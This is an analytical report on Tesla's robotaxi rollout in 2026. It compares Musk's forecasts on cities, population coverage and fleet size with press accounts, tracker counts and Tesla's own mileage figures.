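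Tegtmeyer had a milder explanation. In a clip quoted by BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, he points out "a chase car" and adds, "I think they're using that for validation", meaning that Tesla was checking how the system performed. Tesla trusted the robotaxi to handle emergencies if the staff in the chase car were only observing, but not if their job was to intervene. It is unclear how they would have intervened from another vehicle. BGR raised the possibility of remote control, but none of these accounts describes anyone in a chase car using it.

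*The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) covered the story the next day, crediting Electrek and linking to Tegtmeyer's video. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years. Tesla Finally Started Robotaxi Rides* (Levin, 2026) mentioned a chase car in "one video from a rider". The number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it was. Electrek's claim that chase cars were following all the unsupervised robotaxis was based on the two in Tegtmeyer's video.

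Hurd thought Musk had been "quite literal", because there was no safety monitor in the car. Musk doesn't seem to have tried very hard to hide the chase car. BGR notes that one of his posts congratulating the AI team was a reply to the video in which Tegtmeyer mentions it. Still, someone who read only Musk's announcement would not have known that a second Tesla was involved.

On the earnings call, Musk said that "maybe as of maybe yesterday or so" Tesla no longer had a chase car, and that no one was following the cars in Austin. Elluswamy said that the service was continuing "without any rear car". They were in effect admitting that Tesla had used chase cars until about 27 January. Electrek later wrote that Tesla had confirmed on the call that chase cars followed every unsupervised ride, but neither man said that they had followed every ride.

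An ice storm reached Austin on 24 January, and Tesla paused the service for two days. The robotaxis therefore operated with chase cars for only a few days, and they had operated without them for about a day when Musk announced that the chase cars were gone. Gizmodo asked Tesla whether any paying customer had taken an unsupervised ride and whether a chase car had followed, but had received no answer when it published.

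A chase car is a reasonable precaution in the first days of a test. Electrek accepted that it was probably temporary but correctly objected that the arrangement could not scale. A monitored ride needs one car and one employee, whereas a ride with a chase car needs two cars and at least one employee. At that rate, a million robotaxis would need a million chase cars and a million people in them. The milestone is relevant to Musk's forecasts only if Tesla could do without the second car, so his statement of 28 January was arguably more important than the one on 22 January.

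### What the videos can establish

A video from the back seat is good evidence that no employee was sitting in front on that trip. Together with the statements from Musk and Elluswamy, the January videos leave little doubt that Tesla carried passengers this way.

The press and rider accounts are much weaker evidence about the size of the service. Fortune (2026) noted after the earnings call that it was unclear how many unsupervised rides had taken place. A camera in the car also can't show what remote staff are doing, as The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* pointed out later in the year.

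A few smooth rides also cannot establish that the cars were safe. Suppose that a robotaxi crashed once every 50,000 miles. It would complete about 10,000 five-mile trips between crashes, so almost everyone who filmed a ride would have filmed a ride without a crash. Fortune (2025) reported that on an earlier ride, in July 2025, Tegtmeyer's robotaxi tried to run a railroad crossing as a locomotive approached, and the monitor had to stop it. In an unsupervised car, the software or someone working remotely would have had to notice the train.

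How Tesla chose the passengers is also uncertain. Musk described the trips as "randomly selected paid rides". Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was giving previews to loyal influencers, but acknowledged that ordinary customers might have been riding without posting about it. The videos fit both accounts. Enthusiasts were travelling to Austin to use the service and were more likely than others to film it, so even random selection would have produced mostly enthusiasts' videos.

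### Trying to get a ride

David Moss's experience is some evidence against Gizmodo's theory that Tesla was reserving unsupervised rides for its most devoted supporters. Moss would have been an obvious choice, because he was well known among Tesla fans for driving 10,000 miles on FSD (Supervised) without having to intervene. He went to Austin specifically to ride in an unsupervised car, but Klender reported in *Tesla Robotaxi ride-hailing without a Safety Monitor proves to be difficult* that Moss had not found one after about four days and 38 attempts. Klender writes for Teslarati, which is generally friendly to Tesla, and called the small rollout "a good strategy".

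Moss had taken 42 rides when Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) reported on his search for an unsupervised one, and 54 by the night of 28 January. Gizmodo wrote that all of the first 42 cars had an employee behind the wheel, but Moss mentioned this in his post only for the last five. The employee may have been in the passenger seat on some of the others. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* reported in February that he had got an unsupervised ride after 58 rides with staff on board.

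Moss's record allows a rough estimate of how rare unsupervised rides were. If one ride in twenty had been unsupervised, and each order had been an independent draw, he would have had about a 5% chance of getting none in 58 orders, so the true share was probably lower. It was also lower than the number of cars would suggest. If four of the 32 Austin cars had been unsupervised and had taken an equal share of trips, his chance of getting none would have been less than one in a thousand.

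Location may explain part of the difference. The status check found that the unsupervised cars, when they ran at all, had stayed in a small corridor along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street, so Moss may have taken many of his trips in places where none were available. The cars may also have run limited hours.

An ordinary customer would have had trouble getting any robotaxi. Moss complained that it was "tough to get a ride on the app", even though he kept seeing Teslas that seemed to be mapping the area when they could have been carrying people. Over two days in February, the tracker showed the Austin service as available for only 19% of its operating hours. Someone who wanted an unsupervised ride had to be in the right part of the city when cars were available, and even then might not get one.

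Electrek concluded from the lack of new videos in the first week that the announcement had been "another marketing stunt". It compared the rides to the June 2025 trip in which a Model Y drove itself from the factory to its buyer, which Tesla had not repeated in the following seven months. It also found the timing suspicious because the announcement came six days before the earnings call. But Tesla was already three weeks past its own deadline, and any launch in the rest of January would have fallen close to the call. So few people may have found an unsupervised car because there were only a handful and the service was closed for two days that week. Later events also count against Electrek's conclusion. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by early September the tracking site showed more than 200 unsupervised Teslas across six cities in Texas and Florida.

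### Eight cars and a million

Musk forecast one million robotaxis in a 2019 prediction, or 125,000 for each of the eight unsupervised cars. The ratio is about 31,000 to one for all 32 Model Ys in McKanna's tracker, including those with monitors, and 2,000 to one for Musk's own figure of 500 cars in Austin and the Bay Area combined.

A fleet of eight cars would have to double 17 times to reach a million. The first few unsupervised cars began carrying customers five years and three weeks after the end of 2020, the deadline in Musk's forecast.

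### The population forecast

Tesla fell short of reaching half the US population, or about 170 million people. The size of the shortfall depends on who is counted, so both a strict and a generous estimate are useful.

A strict count includes only people who could take an unsupervised ride, which in January meant people in the South Congress and Lamar corridor, a small part of Austin. Even counting the whole city, about a million residents, gives only 0.6% of the number Musk forecast and 0.3% of the country. The true figure must be much lower, because most of the city was outside the corridor and the cars could serve very few of the people inside it. On the opening day in June 2025, ten or a dozen robotaxis gave 112 rides. At that rate, eight cars would give fewer than 100 rides a day.

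A generous count includes everyone in greater Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, wherever they live in those regions and whether or not the cars have human drivers. In round census figures, greater Austin has about 2.5 million people and the nine counties of the Bay Area have a little under 8 million. The total is roughly 10 million, about 6% of what Musk forecast. This count is far too high, because he specified "autonomous" ride-hailing and every Bay Area car had a human driver.

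The two results differ by a factor of ten, but both are far below half the country's population. Small errors in the population figures or a different boundary for Austin would not change that.

Counting the residents of a service area can also make a service look larger than it is, since Tesla can expand the area without adding cars. By the end of March, the Austin area covered about 245 square miles, roughly 12 times its original size, while Electrek still estimated the unsupervised fleet at four to eight cars.

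### The case for the milestone

The January rides still mattered because members of the public rode through Austin with no Tesla employee in the car, which Tesla had been promising in one form or another for about a decade. Levin called it "a huge milestone for the company" in a sentence that also recalled the million robotaxis due by 2020. Musk missed his last deadline for removing the monitors, 31 December 2025, by 22 days, a small delay after years in which the software was never ready. Even Electrek, which was scathing about the announcement, thought adding unsupervised cars gradually was more responsible than what Musk had been promising.

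There were also signs that the software had improved. Hurd described a new feature in FSD (Supervised) that keeps trying to recover from errors that would previously have made the system hand control to the driver at once. A robotaxi with nobody in front needs some such ability because it has no driver to hand over to, and Hurd thought the feature was probably why Tesla had become more confident. He also reported that Alex Roy and fellow enthusiasts had just travelled from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla without taking over from the software, though the feature was needed twice. Musk had promised that journey by the end of 2017. The drive was still supervised, so it showed that the software could manage a very long trip, but not that it could safely do without a driver.

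The best argument that eight cars could matter to a forecast of a million is that Tesla may already have built a great many potential robotaxis. Levin reports Musk's claim that the Austin Model Ys were mechanically identical to those Tesla sold to customers and differed only in their more advanced software. However, Electrek reported in the same month that Tesla was replacing its Austin cars with new Model Ys that had "added hardware". It did not specify the hardware, so it is unclear whether a customer's Model Y could have done the same job.

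## The January 2026 claims and Tesla's own progress reports

On 22 January 2026, the day Tesla started unsupervised rides in Austin, Musk told Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos that self-driving cars were "essentially a solved problem". He said Tesla had introduced its robotaxi service "in a few cities" and predicted that it would be "very widespread" in the United States by the end of the year. The business site Quartz, which quoted these remarks, described them as mostly repetition.

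"A few cities" was generous, since the service existed in only two places, Austin and the San Francisco area (heise, *Tesla Robotaxis Autonomous in Texas, Musk Promises Wide US Expansion 2026*, 2026).

Tesla's expansion can't show whether self-driving is "solved", because the number of cities a company opens in doesn't depend only on how well its cars drive. The forecast is easier to check because it has a deadline of 31 December 2026, although Musk never said how many cities or people would count as "very widespread".

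Musk closed the session by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. He was talking about the future in general, but someone who set dates this way would nearly always forecast too early, and his record on self-driving looks much like that.

### Seven metro areas by the end of June

Six days later Tesla gave dates in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator that includes the company's 2025 results. A table headed "Planned Robotaxi Coverage" lists nine metropolitan areas. The Bay Area has the status "Safety Driver" and Austin has "Ramping Unsupervised". Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas have only a date, "1H 2026", meaning the first half of the year.

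This is one of the most testable of Tesla's robotaxi forecasts, since anyone with the app could check on 30 June whether the service was running in each of the seven places. But it doesn't specify the kind of supervision, so Tesla could have met the schedule by opening all seven with a safety monitor in every car, as it did in Austin in 2025. A few cars in one suburb would also count, because the forecast sets no minimum size.

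The list's nine metropolitan areas match the eight to ten that Musk had forecast in October 2025 for the end of that year, so Tesla had in effect extended the deadline by six months.

### "Between a quarter and half of the United States"

Tesla published the table at about 3 p.m. in Austin. Its executives held their earnings call at 4:30, the time given in a notice from Tesla (2026). On the call, Musk went much further than the table. According to VectorShift's transcript, he expected Tesla to have fully autonomous vehicles in "somewhere between a quarter and half" of the country by the end of the year, if regulators approved. He said "probably" and "I don't know" before giving the figure.

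He then said "a big factor" would be federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides the states' rules on autonomous vehicles. Without it, Tesla would have to expand city by city or state by state. Even so, he expected Tesla to be in "dozens of major cities by the end of the year".

The forecast of dozens of cities is the firmer one because Musk made it specifically for the case in which Congress did nothing, so the lack of a federal law can't excuse missing it.

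"A quarter of the United States" could refer to people, states or land. Musk probably meant people, because his July 2025 forecast was about half the population. If so, he was forecasting coverage of 85 to 170 million people. That fits "dozens of major cities" quite well, since the 24 largest metropolitan areas hold about two-fifths of the population in round census figures. The new forecast was smaller than the previous one, although Quartz had joked that Musk outruns every deadline with a bigger one. Its upper end equalled the July 2025 forecast, with a deadline a year later, and its lower end was half as large.

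Tesla's own schedule was far more modest. The nine metropolitan areas in the table have about 47 million people, or 14% of the country, even counting all their suburbs and including the Bay Area, where the service used human drivers. If Tesla had opened all nine on time, it would still have needed at least 15 more major cities in the second half of the year to reach the two dozen that "dozens" implies. The table doesn't list any of those additional cities, and Musk didn't name any.

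The gap matters less if Musk's forecast included customers' cars. He spoke of "fully autonomous vehicles", which need not belong to a ride service, and he had just told investors that owners would be able to add their own cars to the fleet. He said Tesla had "millions of cars with AI4 that can do this" (AI4 is the computer in its newer cars). If owners could switch on unsupervised driving, one software update might reach a quarter of the country. But in its April update, Tesla wrote only of efforts to "eventually deploy unsupervised autonomy" on robotaxis and customers' cars.

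### How the dates disappeared

In April 2026 Tesla published a new version of the coverage table, with the same nine metropolitan areas in the same order. Dallas and Houston had moved up to "Ramping Unsupervised", because Tesla had launched in both that month. Tesla had listed Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas for "1H 2026" in January, but now listed them as "Preparations Underway", with no date. It also changed the heading from "Planned Robotaxi Coverage" to "Announced Near-Term Planned Robotaxi Coverage".

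Tesla thus dropped the deadline about two months before it expired. Beside the table in its April update, it wrote that its testing and permit work would let it launch new markets quickly "once we are ready", and that safety was its top priority. The update did not mention the old date for the five cities. The new wording was much less likely to prove false, since preparations are under way in a city from the first day of work until the service opens, however long that takes.

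Dropping the date may have been a reasonable correction, since repeating it would have been worse if Tesla knew by April that five cities would not be ready by June. But a company correcting a schedule would normally give the new date, or at least acknowledge the old one.

Musk did not lower his own forecast to match. According to IT之家's *特斯拉在奥斯汀推出无安全员自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Austin service, he said in May that he expected cars without monitors to become widespread in the US later that year. On 3 June Tesla announced that unsupervised robotaxis were available throughout the Austin metropolitan area. It opened no new metropolitan area in May or June, so by 30 June it had met the schedule in two of the seven places.

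Tesla met the deadline in two of the seven, Dallas and Houston, though press reports can give the impression that it did so in three. A Reuters story, published as The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), says that "up until Tuesday" Tesla had launched in only Dallas, Houston and Miami. That Tuesday was 21 July, three weeks after the deadline, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) dates the Miami launch to July. Tesla announced that it was also in Tampa and Orlando that same Tuesday, the day before its earnings call. The Reuters story notes that several analysts had just commented on the slow expansion.

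In the July update, Tesla described Robotaxi as "live in seven major metros". Five of these were among the seven cities in the January schedule. The other two were Austin and the Bay Area, where the cars use FSD (Supervised), according to a footnote. The remaining two scheduled cities, Phoenix and Las Vegas, still had "Preparations Underway".

### The schedule and the result

| Place | Date given in January 2026 | Actual start | Employee in the car | Status in early December 2026 |
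|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Already open | June 2025; first rides without a monitor in January 2026 | At first, then in a shrinking share of cars | Open |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Already open | July 2025 | Yes, a driver | Open, with a driver |
| Dallas | By 30 June | April 2026 | No | Open |
| Houston | By 30 June | April 2026 | No | Open |
| Miami | By 30 June | July 2026 | No | Open |
| Orlando | By 30 June | Announced 21 July 2026 | No | Open |
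| Tampa | By 30 June | Announced 21 July 2026 | No | Open |
| Phoenix | By 30 June | None reported | – | Not known to be open |
| Las Vegas | By 30 June | None reported | – | Not known to be open |
| Fort Worth | None | 2 November 2026 | No | Open |
| San Antonio | None | 9 November 2026 | No | Open |

The last column's entries for the unsupervised cities come from lists from early November, and no closures have been reported since. The Bay Area's status comes from the July update, and the November lists of unsupervised cities still omit it.

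Tesla opened two of the seven on time and three more about three weeks late, a fairly small miss by the standard of Musk's earlier forecasts. It opened all five with no employee in the car, a stricter standard than that of its January table, which would have allowed monitors. Phoenix and Las Vegas were more than five months overdue by early December.

The latest information on Phoenix and Las Vegas is from 28 October, when CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026) reported that Tesla had named them as new markets, along with San Antonio and Jacksonville, Florida. Tesla was supposed to have opened in Phoenix and Las Vegas four months earlier.

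Fort Worth was not among the four, but Tesla opened there first, at 6 a.m. on 2 November. It was the first new city since Orlando and Tampa in July. San Antonio followed a week later. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026) noted that Tesla announced the launch on X shortly after midnight that day, less than two weeks after first mentioning the city. *Tesla Robotaxi begins San Antonio service* (Karlis, 2026) confirmed the launch that afternoon.

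Musk's dates in 2025 were also most reliable when they were only weeks away. Tesla met less than a third of the January schedule, which set dates up to five months ahead. Service in San Antonio began less than two weeks after Tesla announced it, presumably because the work was nearly done by then. But short notice doesn't guarantee a launch, since Tesla named Phoenix and Las Vegas alongside San Antonio and neither was known to have opened five weeks later.

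### Why it went city by city

Before the Austin launch in 2025, Musk described Tesla's technology as "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's slower, city-by-city method. On the July 2026 earnings call, Tesla's executives explained why the company was now expanding city by city too. Lars Moravy, the vice-president of vehicle engineering, said that rules differ between cities and that Tesla was making sure it met them one at a time. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said more broadly that operations as well as software had "different kinks", which the company wanted to deal with in a small fleet before a much larger deployment.

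Moravy's explanation fits part of the pattern. All eight cities with unsupervised service are in Texas or Florida, and the two scheduled cities that have not opened are in Arizona and Nevada, where Tesla would have had to meet a new state's requirements. But Orlando and Tampa also missed the June date, even though they are in the same state as Miami. Taneja's answer is harder to reconcile with the earlier forecasts, because it means a robotaxi service needs more than a car that can drive anywhere. In each city, someone also has to charge and clean the cars, brief the local fire department and deal with problems.

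Ashok Elluswamy was more bullish. He told analysts that growth in robotaxi miles was "literally exponential" but still at an early stage, which made it hard for outsiders to comprehend. The number of cities with unsupervised rides also roughly doubled each quarter at first, from one in January to three in April and six in July. At that rate Tesla would have had 12 by October, but it had six then and eight in November. The city count no longer supports Musk's forecast, which was about places, though it doesn't refute Elluswamy's claim about miles.

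### What a list of cities leaves out

A list like Tesla's is useful evidence of where service has launched, because riders would quickly notice if a listed city had no cars. Each addition also means that Tesla was confident enough in its software to run it without an employee on roads it had not served before, and that the state had not stopped it. The list is most useful for ruling cities out, since people in Phoenix, for example, can't get a ride if Phoenix isn't on it.

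The number of cities with Robotaxi service is weak evidence of how many people can use it. Reuters found that in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando, Tesla had confined the service to quieter neighbourhoods outside the city centres. In July, people living in central Miami had no service in their area, even though Miami was a Robotaxi city.

Tesla later expanded its Houston service area into the shape of a rocket. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had only 34 cars to cover the area. Two days later, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) quoted the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, an independent site that follows the service, as saying that the map included downtown spots where the cars would not go. Tesla is unlikely to have chosen the rocket shape to match where its cars drive best, so the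 map is a poor guide to where they work.

San Antonio has the same problem on a larger scale. Its service area covers about 274 square miles, the most of any Tesla city at launch, and about a million people live inside it, according to *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted German article based on Electrek and Robotaxi Tracker. But earlier measurements in Texas suggest that riders can often book trips in only part of the area Tesla advertises.

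The list also counts each city once, no matter how many cars it has. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that Nevada's regulator granted Tesla 10 cars for Las Vegas in August, though the company had asked for up to 5,000. If Tesla had put those 10 cars on the road, it could have claimed another of its seven cities.

The labels in the table also hide changes over time. Austin was "Ramping Unsupervised" in January, when a few cars had no monitor and dozens still had one, and it had the same label in April and July. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported on 20 August that the fleet there now appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The label covered every stage between those two states, so an investor comparing the three tables could not have seen that Austin had made a good deal of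 progress.

Tesla's January table counted metropolitan areas. By that measure, its eight cities with unsupervised service are seven metropolitan areas, because Fort Worth is in the same one as Dallas, which Tesla had opened in April.

### "Very widespread", with under four weeks left

By early December, people could ride in a Tesla with no employee on board in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. This was a large expansion from late January, when the service had a handful of unsupervised cars in a small part of one city. Tesla also did not go back to using monitors in the new cities, although that would have made expansion easier.

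The service is still regional. It covers eight cities in two states, which would not usually count as "very widespread" in the US. A third state, California, has only the version with a driver.

On 9 November Tesla's eight unsupervised cities covered about 4.2 million people, according to an automatically generated brief on the Chinese news site DoNews. The figure needs some caution because of its source, but it is plausible, given that San Antonio alone accounts for about a million. It is a little over 1% of the US population. The lower figure Musk gave on the earnings call was a quarter of the population, about twenty times as many people.

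The forecast fails even under more generous counts. The metropolitan areas around the eight cities, including suburbs where Tesla offers no rides, have about 34 million people, or 10% of the US population. Texas and Florida together have about 16%. The total exceeds a quarter only if all of California is added, but Musk's forecast was for fully autonomous vehicles.

To reach "dozens of major cities", Tesla would need to operate in at least 24, which means opening in 16 more by 31 December. It had opened in seven since Musk made the forecast, and in no more than three in any one month.

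## Mileage figures, fleet counts and test rides in 2026

On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked why the fleet still seemed to be "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Ashok Elluswamy replied that robotaxis drive almost continuously, while people use their own cars for perhaps a couple of hours a day, so a few vehicles can cover a lot of miles. He said Tesla therefore tracks unsupervised miles instead of counting vehicles (Tesla, 2026).

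Mileage is a good measure of how much the software drives without an employee in the car. But Musk forecast numbers of cars and people, and the best figures for those come from outside Tesla.

### The mileage totals

Around March, Electrek complained that Tesla published no monthly mileage, so outsiders could not judge whether the service was getting safer. Tesla gave its first useful total on 22 July. By then, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, including 380,000 without a monitor, according to a Reuters story published by CTV News (2026). An employee was therefore still in the car for about 85% of the paid miles.

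It is slightly unclear whether the 380,000 miles include empty trips to pick someone up. Reuters counted them as part of the paid miles, but Elluswamy said only that the cars had driven that far, and *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) also describes the figure as the fleet's mileage.

On 3 September Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that the first 380,000 had taken more than a year of Robotaxi operation. That understates the early pace, because Tesla had been carrying passengers without monitors for only six months. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) noted that Tesla did not break the million down by city.

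By the end of September the total was nearly two million. This figure appears in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, and in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results.

Tesla published the next total in its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. According to an automatically generated brief on DoNews, the total was 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. The brief lists California among the states covered, although Tesla can't carry passengers there without a driver. But the total is too small to include all the miles driven with monitors. Tesla had driven 2.1 million of those by July, and adding them to the two million unsupervised miles would have given more than four million by the end of September.

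On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. The table gives the whole series. The doubling time is how long the total would take to double at its growth rate since the row above.

| Date (2026) | Total miles | Tesla's description | Average per week since the previous total | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | Unsupervised | – | – |
| 3 September | 1 million | Unsupervised | 100,000 | 31 days |
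| 30 September | Nearly 2 million | Unsupervised | 260,000 | 27 days |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | Probably unsupervised | 430,000 | 28 days |
| 2 December | 10 million | "Autonomous" | 1.1 million | 27 days |

### What the ten million miles include

"Autonomous" is a looser word than "unsupervised", and Tesla has used similar language for rides with a monitor on board. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla gave no details, so the 10 million miles might include supervised rides or testing from before Tesla sold rides. If they include the 2.1 million miles customers had travelled with monitors by July, the unsupervised total is at most 7.9 million. Bay Area rides since then would lower that maximum further.

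There is fairly good evidence that Tesla continued the unsupervised series. *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese site Sina, reports that Tesla updated its public mileage counter at the same time. The fleet was averaging 370,793 kilometres a day, up from 129,713 about six weeks earlier. The earlier rate comes to 564,000 miles a week, which is within about 1% of the 558,000 driverless miles that *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives for Tesla's best week up to late October.

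The total fits too. The daily rate rose from about 81,000 miles to 230,000. If it rose steadily over the 45 days after 18 October, the cars would have added about 7 million miles to the earlier 3.1 million, for a total of almost exactly ten million. All these numbers come from Tesla, so the match is evidence of what the company counted but can't confirm that it counted correctly.

### A doubling time of about a month

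If growth was exponential, as Elluswamy claimed on the July call, the miles in the series should double at regular intervals.

Between 22 July and 3 September, the total grew from 380,000 to one million. This is equivalent to doubling about every 31 days, or growing 17% a week, well above the "more than 10% a week" that Musk mentioned on the same call. At 10% a week, doubling would take about seven weeks.

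One interval can't show that growth is exponential, because a curve of almost any shape can pass through two points. The later totals support Elluswamy's claim, since the doubling time stayed between 27 and 31 days through four intervals while average weekly mileage grew roughly tenfold. Even if the ten million includes 2.1 million miles with monitors, the last doubling time lengthens only to about 33 days. Elluswamy also predicted in July that double-digit weekly growth would continue for the rest of the year. It had as of early December, and few of Tesla's other robotaxi forecasts have been as accurate.

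His account of the first half of the year is harder to support. He said that unsupervised miles had grown at double-digit weekly rates since the beginning of 2026, which would mean at least a sixfold increase between late January and early June. Outside counts put the unsupervised fleet at up to eight cars early in the year and 14 around June. Mileage could have grown faster than the fleet if each car drove longer hours, but Tesla has not published the weekly figures needed to check his claim.

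If the recent trend continues, Tesla should reach about 20 million miles around the end of December. Extending the trend to a million robotaxis is much less safe. If the fleet doubled every month from 1,300, the latest outside count, it would take nearly ten doublings, or until September 2027, to reach a million. The fleet would pass 10,000 cars in early March and then need another 10,000 within a month. By 苏's figures, Tesla's installed capacity for the Cybercab is just over 125,000 a year, or about 10,400 a month. To keep doubling after that, Tesla would have to expand the factory, divert large numbers of Model Ys from sale, or enrol customers' cars. Elluswamy said in October that he expected the first customers' cars to join around the second quarter of 2027.

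Growth could also stop for reasons that can't be predicted from mileage figures. Musk told investors in July that if a robotaxi injured even one person, regulators would "immediately clamp down". He may have been exaggerating, but the risk grows with mileage unless the software improves.

Growth in miles also doesn't mean that the service is spreading across the country. Lambert reports that Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in the week to 18 October, up 30% from the week before. That was nearly four-fifths of the 558,000 miles Tesla drove in all its markets in its best week, and the other five cities with unsupervised service accounted for about 120,000. Most of the growth could come from adding cars in Austin, without expanding service elsewhere.

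### Counting the cars

Robotaxi Tracker, the main outside source on the fleet, combines sightings by volunteers with public data. Its car counts are therefore largely independent of Tesla, but Lambert explains that its mileage charts use figures from Tesla's weekly safety report. News stories that cite the tracker for mileage are indirectly citing Tesla.

The size of Tesla's fleet also depends on which cars are counted. Around June, Electrek reported that the Texas motor vehicle department had authorised 42 Tesla robotaxis. The tracker had seen 31 cars on the road across all markets in the previous seven days, 14 of them running without a monitor. The figure of 42 is a legal limit for one state, and 31 is a measure of recent activity. Only the figure of 14 is relevant to Musk's forecasts of driverless cars.

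Volunteers can miss cars, especially when few people are looking. Electrek counted one unsupervised car in about March, but estimated four to eight by the end of that month. Such differences are large relative to a fleet this small, but they hardly matter when comparing the fleet with a forecast of a million.

The largest discrepancy is in Musk's January figure of more than 500 cars in Austin and the Bay Area. The tracker counted 31 in June, less than a tenth as many, though it may have missed many of the Bay Area cars. Tesla's own mileage also makes it hard to believe that 500 cars were in regular use. If 500 cars had driven all 2.5 million paid miles between Musk's statement and 22 July, each would have averaged only 29 miles a day with passengers. The real average must have been lower, since Tesla had already logged more than a million miles by the previous October. Musk may have counted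 every car that had ever carried a customer, or cars that mostly stood idle.

The company's figures and outside figures agree much better from the summer onwards. A total of 380,000 miles growing by 17% a week implies that the unsupervised cars were driving about 60,000 miles a week in late July. At 170 miles a day each, that would take about 50 cars, in line with Langan's "dozens". The tracker's count was just over 200 unsupervised cars in early September and more than 1,300 cars of all kinds by 2 December, according to Kothari.

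Dividing the 230,000 miles a day on Tesla's counter by 1,300 cars gives 177 miles per car, a believable figure for a taxi that works most of the day. The true average for unsupervised cars may be higher, because the 1,300 probably includes some Bay Area cars with drivers. This is the best independent check on Tesla's recent mileage, because if the company had inflated its miles several times over, the daily distance per car would be implausibly high.

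### The Cybercab enters service

Much of the growth since September has come with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began using it for customers' rides in Austin on 3 September, nearly two years after unveiling it. In the headline of *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, TechRadar doubted that the car would help Tesla catch Waymo.

Tesla could not deploy large numbers of Cybercabs immediately. Musk explained in July that the car has a new chassis, so the company first had to collect driving data specific to it, using Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals. Tesla had millions of Model Ys on the road to learn from but no comparable fleet of Cybercabs.

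According to 苏, Musk said on the October earnings call that the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold in about a month. That multiple is hard to interpret without a starting number, but an automatically generated DoNews brief put the fleet at more than 300 on 9 November, which suggests Tesla started with about 30 or fewer. Kothari reports that by early December Cybercabs were also running in Dallas, and Tesla planned to introduce them in Miami on 10 December.

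Cybercabs are easier to interpret in the fleet count than Model Ys, because a production Cybercab can't have an employee at the wheel, as a Model Y might. The Cybercab also ties future growth to factory output. Elluswamy said in July that Tesla had set its Cybercab production targets to roughly match the expected growth in unsupervised miles. In October, Lars Moravy said that every Cybercab built so far was going to Tesla's own fleet.

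### Test rides and waiting times

Reuters reporters tried the service in Dallas and Houston in the weeks after it opened there in April. They found long waits and, at times, no cars. The CTV News version of the story gives neither the number of attempts nor the length of the waits, so readers can't calculate an average wait. The tests are still useful because the reporters looked for rides as customers would, whereas enthusiasts' videos mostly show trips that someone managed to get.

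The tracker's numbers help explain the result. Electrek reported only seven active cars in Dallas in about June. With so few, two or three riders in the wrong part of the zone could leave everyone else waiting. The tests and the count used different methods, and both point to a shortage of cars. However, they cover the spring and early summer, and the fleet is far larger now. Waits in Austin may have become much shorter, but growth there is weak evidence of shorter waits in Houston.

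In Houston, both the service area and the fleet grew. Lambert writes that the zone covered about 25 square miles at its launch in April and lay miles from the city centre. By the end of October it stretched to downtown, and 34 driverless Model Ys served it. A larger zone lets people make more useful trips, but it also spreads the cars out and keeps each one busy for longer.

If idle cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one grows with the square root of the area per car. In a zone of 275 square miles, roughly the size of San Antonio's, the nearest of ten idle cars would be about 2.6 miles away on average, in a straight line. Quadrupling the idle cars to forty would halve that to 1.3 miles, while quadrupling the area without adding cars would double it.

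The October DoNews brief reported that Tesla had extended service to run from 6 a.m. to midnight, and 常岩CY attributes the jump in daily mileage to longer hours as well as more cars. Longer hours help someone who needs a ride late in the evening, but they may not help a commuter who can't find a car at eight in the morning.

### How many people the service covers

The November DoNews brief counted 4.2 million people in the eight cities with unsupervised service. That is about 1.2% of the US population, whereas Musk had forecast that the service would reach half the population by the end of 2025.

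The share has probably risen a little. Kothari reports that Tesla has since extended the Austin zone to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, which together have about 200,000 residents according to census figures. Including all of them would bring the share to 1.3%.

Not everyone who lives where Tesla offers rides can get one when they want it. On the opening day in June 2025, the average ride was about four and a half miles. If that were still the average and every mile carried a passenger, 230,000 miles a day would amount to about 51,000 rides a day, or one for every 80 or so residents. The real number is probably lower, because the cars drive some miles empty and the larger zones allow longer trips.

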